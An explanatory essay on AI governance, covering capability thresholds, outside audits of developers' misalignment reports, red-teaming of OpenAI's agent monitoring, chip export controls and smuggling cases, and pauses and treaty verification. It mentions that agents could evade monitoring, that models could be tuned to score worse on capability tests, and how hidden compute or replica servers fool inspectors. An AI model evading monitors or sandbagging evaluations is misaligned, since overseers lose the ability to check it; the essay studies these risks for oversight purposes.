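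Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would still apply to a developer that found a way to train an equally good predictor with less compute. It would also apply to distilled models based on what they could do, however little compute their training took. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

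Kaplan's objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming but no better, and sometimes worse, at predicting ordinary text. Cheating would also be easier than on most tests, because a company trying to stay under the limit would want a bad score. It could adjust the model to make less confident predictions during the test. Evaluators would need direct access to the model and a secret set of texts, and would have to account for differences in how companies divide text into tokens.

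Perplexity might still be useful alongside compute, since a developer would then have to stay outside both thresholds to escape attention. So far it has been proposed only for an agreement between companies, and no law uses it.

### Checking what developers report

A developer's safety report can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developer did not intend). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from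 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A regulator that read only the report's conclusion would have judged July's models correctly but might have felt reassured about later ones without good reason. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A detailed, voluntary report can therefore leave out facts that would change an expert's view, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone or wrote the report for show.

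Outside inspection has already changed what one company does. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided that monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). One case is weak evidence, but it fits the Californian workplace study, in which inspections led to fewer injuries.

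Both companies have since given assessors longer access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

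When METR assessed how quickly AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could still see it.

The companies also chose their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangements. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to invite outside assessors. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use any.

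## AI chip export controls and the smuggling trade

The United States cannot fine a developer in Beijing for training a powerful model, so since October 2022 it has tried to limit the chips that Chinese companies can get. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past the controls, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

### Few makers, many resellers

An advanced AI chip passes through five stages on its way to a user:

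1. ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
2. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses those machines to make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia.
3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
4. Manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine.
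5. Distributors, cloud companies and data centre operators in dozens of countries buy the servers, and some of them lease or resell them.

The first three stages are chokepoints. ASML has never delivered its most advanced type of machine to China, so SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, works with an older type. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 of them that year, though other estimates were higher.

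Chips have got past the controls even at the chokepoints. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company after investigators found a part TSMC had made for it inside a Huawei processor. But most smuggling happens at the last two stages, where there are far more companies to watch. The permit system for industrial alcohol had the same weakness during Prohibition.

### What American law allows in December 2026

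The US government has both tightened and loosened the controls. The first rules barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and in October 2023 the government extended the ban to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

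In January 2026 the administration also began to consider applications to sell the much more powerful H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the administration approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

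The Chinese government then restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. If they had all come from that quarter's sales, they would have cost only $4,000 each, so most must have come from other sales, or one of the figures is wrong. Nvidia said in mid-November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips but did not explain why.

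Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would keep them off limits for at least 18 more months. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes:

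- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is.
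- Chip factories outside China face stricter checks on whom they are really making advanced chips for.

The second change closes a large gap, since a Chinese company could previously rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. These chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

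Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, so someone has to find out what a rented chip is being used for.

Chinese companies still have some legal ways to get access to chips. McGuire points out that the controls do not stop companies from selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned firms there had leased or sold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

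### The court cases

The Justice Department has announced four large smuggling cases since November 2025. Most of the details below are allegations, and the outcomes come from accounts by prosecutors or reporters.

| Case | Goods | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips, plus two shipments that officers stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | From American warehouses under false descriptions | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
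| Super Micro, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | One man charged |

The facts are firmest in the Houston case. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports of AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million from China to pay for the chips. Prosecutors charged another defendant, Fanyue Gong, with conspiring to smuggle, and say his workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. They also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Chinese company's American subsidiary, with conspiring to break export law. The government seized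 more than $50 million in chips and cash.

The Tampa defendants allegedly bought their chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any property. They face charges of breaking export law, smuggling and money laundering, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

The largest case involves Super Micro. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, conspired with its Taiwan manager, Steven Chang, and a broker, Willy Sun, to divert servers to China. They allege that a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself, and sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million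 worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. The three men are charged with conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States.

When Super Micro's auditors visited the buyer in August 2025, they counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas because the real machines had already left. They also say Sun helped prepare replicas for a later inspection by the Commerce Department, where he posed as a law firm's assistant. As in Volkswagen's emissions tests, the company under examination knew what the inspectors would check and when.

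Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). His plea deal requires him to give evidence if prosecutors ask. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro stressed that it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

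The October indictment concerns Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) names the third countries as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports of these chips to either country did not need a licence at the time, so a shipment falsely declared as ending there could look lawful when it left the United States. The November rule is meant to prevent this.

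Taiwan has begun to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with Blackwell chips; 74 of the servers had allegedly reached China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports the indictment and also counts 14 defendants in five American cases, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

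### How many chips get through

Court cases cover only the smugglers whom investigators caught. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate of the whole trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

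Analysts thought that Nvidia had lawfully sold China about a million H20s in 2024, more chips than were smuggled. In the arithmetic used for training, an H20 is about 15% as fast as an H100, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were on average as good as an H100, smuggling supplied about half of the training capacity that China gained from Nvidia that year. The share would be about 6% if 10,000 chips were smuggled and two-thirds if 300,000 were. This comparison understates the H20's value because the chip is better at running finished models than at training them.

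Counting China's own chips lowers the smuggled share. If Huawei made 200,000 chips, each about 80% as powerful as an H100, smuggled chips would account for roughly a third of the new capacity from these three sources. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines an official's ceiling for 2025 with estimates for 2024.

A newer and much higher estimate comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which concludes that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough to run just over a million of them.

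Part of the evidence comes from customs statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

Many of those machines could be ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. By comparison, lawful H200 sales at the autumn's rate would come to $9.6 billion a year.

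Nanos and colleagues sell detailed versions of this data. One cannot tell from a high average price which servers held restricted chips or whether a particular sale broke the law. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips re-exported from the United States, which the analysts believe are the largest source. Still, customs records from two governments are better evidence than reports from anonymous traders.

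### Black-market prices

In June 2023 Reuters found traders in Shenzhen selling A100 chips for about $20,000, twice the usual price. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that servers with eight Blackwell chips were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States.

A smuggler with no other costs could lose half of his shipments at the 2023 price and still break even, but only a third at a 50% markup, according to the break-even formula for drug smuggling. Smugglers also pay middlemen, shippers and front companies, so the true limit is lower.

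Actual losses look much smaller. If governments seized $500 million of chips a year from an $11 billion trade, smugglers would lose 4.5% of their goods and could cover the loss by raising prices 5%. Seizures in the Houston case took a far larger share, more than $50 million from a scheme worth at least $160 million, but police had broken up that network.

The threat of prison adds little to the price of each server because the shipments are large. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would be about 1,275 machines at $400,000 each. Suppose that three organisers each faced a 10% chance of a 20-year sentence, and that each would need $50 million to accept such a sentence. Together they would want $15 million for the risk, or about $11,800 a server, which is 3% of the price. Street drug dealers have to recover their payment for risk from sales of a few hundred grams.

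Seizures should hurt chip smugglers more than cocaine smugglers. A cocaine smuggler who loses a load can replace it for about a tenth of what it would have sold for in Miami. A chip smuggler with a 50% markup pays two-thirds of the selling price for the goods, so losing one shipment wipes out the profit from two successful ones. Seizing more shipments would therefore deter smuggling more than longer prison sentences would, at least until buyers agreed to pay more.

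A developer that pays a 50% markup on smuggled chips gets a third fewer for its money. It may also get no warranty or technical support from Nvidia, and it has to assemble a large cluster from whatever smugglers can deliver.

### The agency and the seller

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this task. It has roughly 500 to 600 staff to control exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Grunewald and Fist noted that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

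The servers that Super Micro's buyer allegedly diverted in three weeks were worth more than twice the bureau's annual budget. If the $11 billion estimate is right, the illegal trade is worth about 47 times that budget. The bureau also does not always control its own rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November controls, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

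Much of the checking therefore falls to the companies that sell the chips. Employers' reports to tax authorities work well partly because employers can deduct the wages they report. Nvidia has no similar incentive to check its buyers. It earns the same whether a chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to China, and it may lose a customer by asking too many questions.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China.

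Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars of AI chips. McGuire, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, lists several warning signs. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity became its owner and three weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

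In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire complains that Huang would not say how many chips Megaspeed received. McGuire sees a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

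Huang's defence may be true and still show a weakness in the law. A company that must not sell to buyers it believes are smugglers has a reason not to look closely at them. Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer only after Congress began to investigate.

### Tracking and disabling chips

Inspectors who count servers can mistake replicas for real ones. Chips with built-in location verification would be harder to fake. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips and make sellers report signs of diversion.

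One method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip replies with a code that only its built-in secret key can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

*d* = *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between the message and the reply. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away, so it is not in China. Someone could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer, and a replica could not reply at all.

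In his statement, Huang mentioned Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling. Nvidia first presented its tracking software as optional for customers, and smugglers would presumably not install it. A mandatory check would still need staff to follow up on every chip that stopped responding, because some would just be broken or switched off. It would also miss a Chinese company that rents a chip lawfully located in Malaysia.

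A register of chips could record who owns each one. Officials would start with better information than Connecticut had on rifles, because a few manufacturers know the serial number and first buyer of every new chip. But each resale would need a report, and the people most likely to divert chips would be the least likely to send one. The replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers, so a register would have to identify each chip by a key inside it.

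*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls rely on officials being able to detect diversion and check who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no means of doing either. It rates possible remedies as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

| Measure | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | They don't cover chips that a company runs itself |
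| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable where customers cooperate; near-term where they don't | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Cloud companies would have to share information |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

The first three would help enforce the new limits on remote access. The recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the test used ordinary research computing.

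On-chip licensing would go further and stop a chip from working once it had used up its permitted operations. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so there is room for them. But by the taxonomy's estimates, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Even if chip companies started work in December 2026, licensing could not have much effect before mid-2032, and it would never cover the chips that people already own.

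Existing chips contain counters that engineers use to find faults, but anyone who controls a chip's basic software can access them. Because no chip can resist every attack by a government, the taxonomy recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This makes sense for a treaty that lets inspectors in, but it would not help with a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre that American inspectors cannot visit.

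Nvidia objected in 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could attack an off switch. The Chinese government had already summoned the company that summer over suspected "back doors" in the H20 chip. Both concerns apply less to location checks, which need not let anyone disable a chip. Location checks could still discourage lawful foreign buyers from choosing American products.

### Whether the controls have failed

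Huang called the controls "a failure" in 2025, mainly because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Critics can also point to smuggling. Smugglers may be supplying China with as many chips as Nvidia sells there under license, and the largest known diversion continued despite inspections by both the manufacturer and the government.

Without controls, Chinese companies could have bought chips openly, in any quantity, at the normal price. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A 50% markup also suggests that buyers wanted more chips than they could easily get. It is less clear how much of the current shortage is due to American law, because the Chinese government has kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had approved.

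The answer also depends on the aim of the controls. They can succeed in keeping China's total computing capacity below America's despite heavy leakage, and higher prices and smaller clusters help achieve that aim. But they have already failed if the aim is to stop any Chinese company from training a model above a fixed threshold. About 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 69 days, and several Chinese companies each received about 10,000 H200s with the American government's permission.

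The chip controls also meet only some of the conditions that made the Quaalude control last. Newcomers cannot quickly copy ASML's machines or TSMC's factories, and Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate. But officials cannot track every server because there are too many lawful buyers. Demand for chips is also growing, whereas CFC smugglers lost their customers as people replaced old equipment.

The November rule immediately affected lawful business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If shipments through Malaysia fell, smugglers might only have changed routes, as they did when Prohibition agents cut the liquor trade at Detroit and it grew elsewhere on the river. Chinese customs figures for servers made in Taiwan would be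 a better test of whether smuggling had declined, because they count machines that arrive by any declared route.

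## Pauses in AI development and the search for hidden computing power

A pause in AI development would restrict what the owners of computing power may do with it, in the United States as well as in China, whereas chip controls restrict who may own it. People use "pause" for at least four different measures, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

| Type of pause | Whom it binds | What has to stop | Who checks |
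|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own delay | The company that announces it | Whatever the company chooses, such as one training run | The company, and any outside evaluators it lets in |
| A national order | Named developers in one country | Training or research above a set limit | A government agency, probably with auditors |
| A data centre moratorium | Builders of new data centres | Construction above a set size | Planning and electricity officials |
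| An international ban | Governments that sign, and everyone under their jurisdiction | Large training runs and some research | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies |

### A company's own delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

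He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with a model that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the estimate and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued.

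Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of each:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

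Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimated that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement, but a company that could pass off a new model as an update to an old one would wait less often.

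The METR staff who have access to Anthropic might notice if pretraining started early, but they could not make the company wait. The delay also does not bind its competitors.

### An order to named companies

Amodei also wants the US government to be able to block both training inside a company and commercial releases if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. Amodei does not support a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

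The government could easily find the companies, and its June 2026 order making Anthropic withdraw two models showed that it could act quickly against one of them. But customers notice when a model is withdrawn and cannot see a training run, so an inspector enforcing a pause would have to find out how much of a data centre's computing goes to training and how much to answering customers' questions.

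In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. The companies would then limit the share they use for research on making models more capable. In an example disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to this research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable system.

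The audits would have to be very accurate. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could get round almost any limit on AI research by using chips that nobody monitors. Suppose a developer has a million H100s and reports 7% of them as idle. If it secretly ran those 70,000 chips at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to trigger the EU's rules, in about four days. Even 1% of its chips could do so in a month. An auditor who checked 99% of the company's computing could therefore miss a training run of that size.

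Employees might report what an auditor missed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. People who already want a slowdown are more likely to obey an order to pause and to object if their employer breaks it.

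An order would still have to specify what companies must slow down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means in practice, and warns that legislators may adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. A cap on one category of computing is specific, but companies would have good reason to dispute which projects belong in that category.

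### A moratorium on new data centres

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. Governor Hochul's executive order applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause lasts a year, while officials write guidelines to protect residents and the environment (CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers*). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

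Local governments have gone further. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In New York, some legislators think Hochul's order is too weak, and a bill with stringent rules for data centres is on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

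Hochul's pause on building large data centres is the easiest of the four to enforce, because a builder cannot hide a large construction site and officials can refuse permits or a connection to the electricity grid. But it would do little to stop dangerous training. A data centre just under the 50-megawatt limit could hold about 50,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. Companies can also put faster chips in their existing buildings or build in another state. The order was meant to protect the grid, the water supply and nearby residents, and it may do that well.

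### Two designs for an international ban

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. The full draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would work as follows:

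1. The United States and China lead a coalition of countries. They are the first members of its Executive Council, and each has a veto. A technical body coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the rules.
2. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They also ban further training of more than 10²³ FLOP on models that already existed when the agreement began.
3. A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an official list. Smaller runs need no permission.
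4. Within 120 days, members register every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and move it to a monitored facility if it is not already in one. Owners keep their chips and may use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.
5. Members track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.
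6. Members share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. If the Executive Council orders an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
7. Members respond to violations with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they may sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its data centres.

The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will get more from the same computing power.

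The treaty text requires every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be registered within 120 days, a deadline that looks unrealistic even by the draft's own schedule. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would then spend up to two years finding the rest. The delay is less serious because the largest clusters, which would be monitored first, contain most of the chips.

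Chip owners would have more reason to cooperate than rifle owners in Connecticut and New York did. The draft suggests that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything.

The inspection rule has a more serious flaw. The Executive Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although the refusal would look suspicious and the other would still have its intelligence agencies.

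A second proposal relies more on the chips themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" that would make forbidden training physically difficult as well as illegal. They suggest 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, ten times the MIRI limit. Their system has three stages, which they compare to taxation:

1. Governance sets the rules, as a tax code does. Governments decide how many chips factories may make, who may buy them and how much computing a training run may use.
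2. Enforcement prevents most violations in advance, as employers do when they withhold tax from wages. Chips refuse to work above a limit or without a licence, and sellers check their customers. Governments seize illegal chips and fine data centres that break the rules.
3. Verification catches what enforcement missed, as a tax audit does. Auditors compare supply records and computing logs with what companies have declared.

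Experts would lower the ceiling as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. The comparison with payroll tax would fit well if chips could count and limit their own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of on-chip counting. For chips that people already own, the pause button would depend on the same records and inspectors as the MIRI draft.

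### Three enforcement problems

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of such agreements into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors can check a monitored data centre by installing cameras, measuring its electricity use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power. According to the paper, these measures are enough to solve the first problem, provided that the host government cooperates.

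Tracking new chips is also feasible because so few companies make them. Governments would have to follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, since smugglers have mostly obtained chips from resellers further down the supply chain. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production.

The hardest problem is finding chips already in use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch has located hold just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

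Satellites can find many of the other data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a fairly small building, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

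One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The paper therefore concludes that investigators can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. It notes that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also says that a determined government or company might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

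Electricity records are of limited use in finding hidden data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do some factories and the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified.

### What a hidden cluster could do

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 10,000 of them perform 3.5 × 10²³. The time needed to break each limit depends on the size of the cluster:

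| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Detection by satellite, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | Difficult |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | Very difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Very difficult |

Scher and colleagues give times about 40% as long, because they assume that developers would use less precise arithmetic and keep the chips busier. They estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

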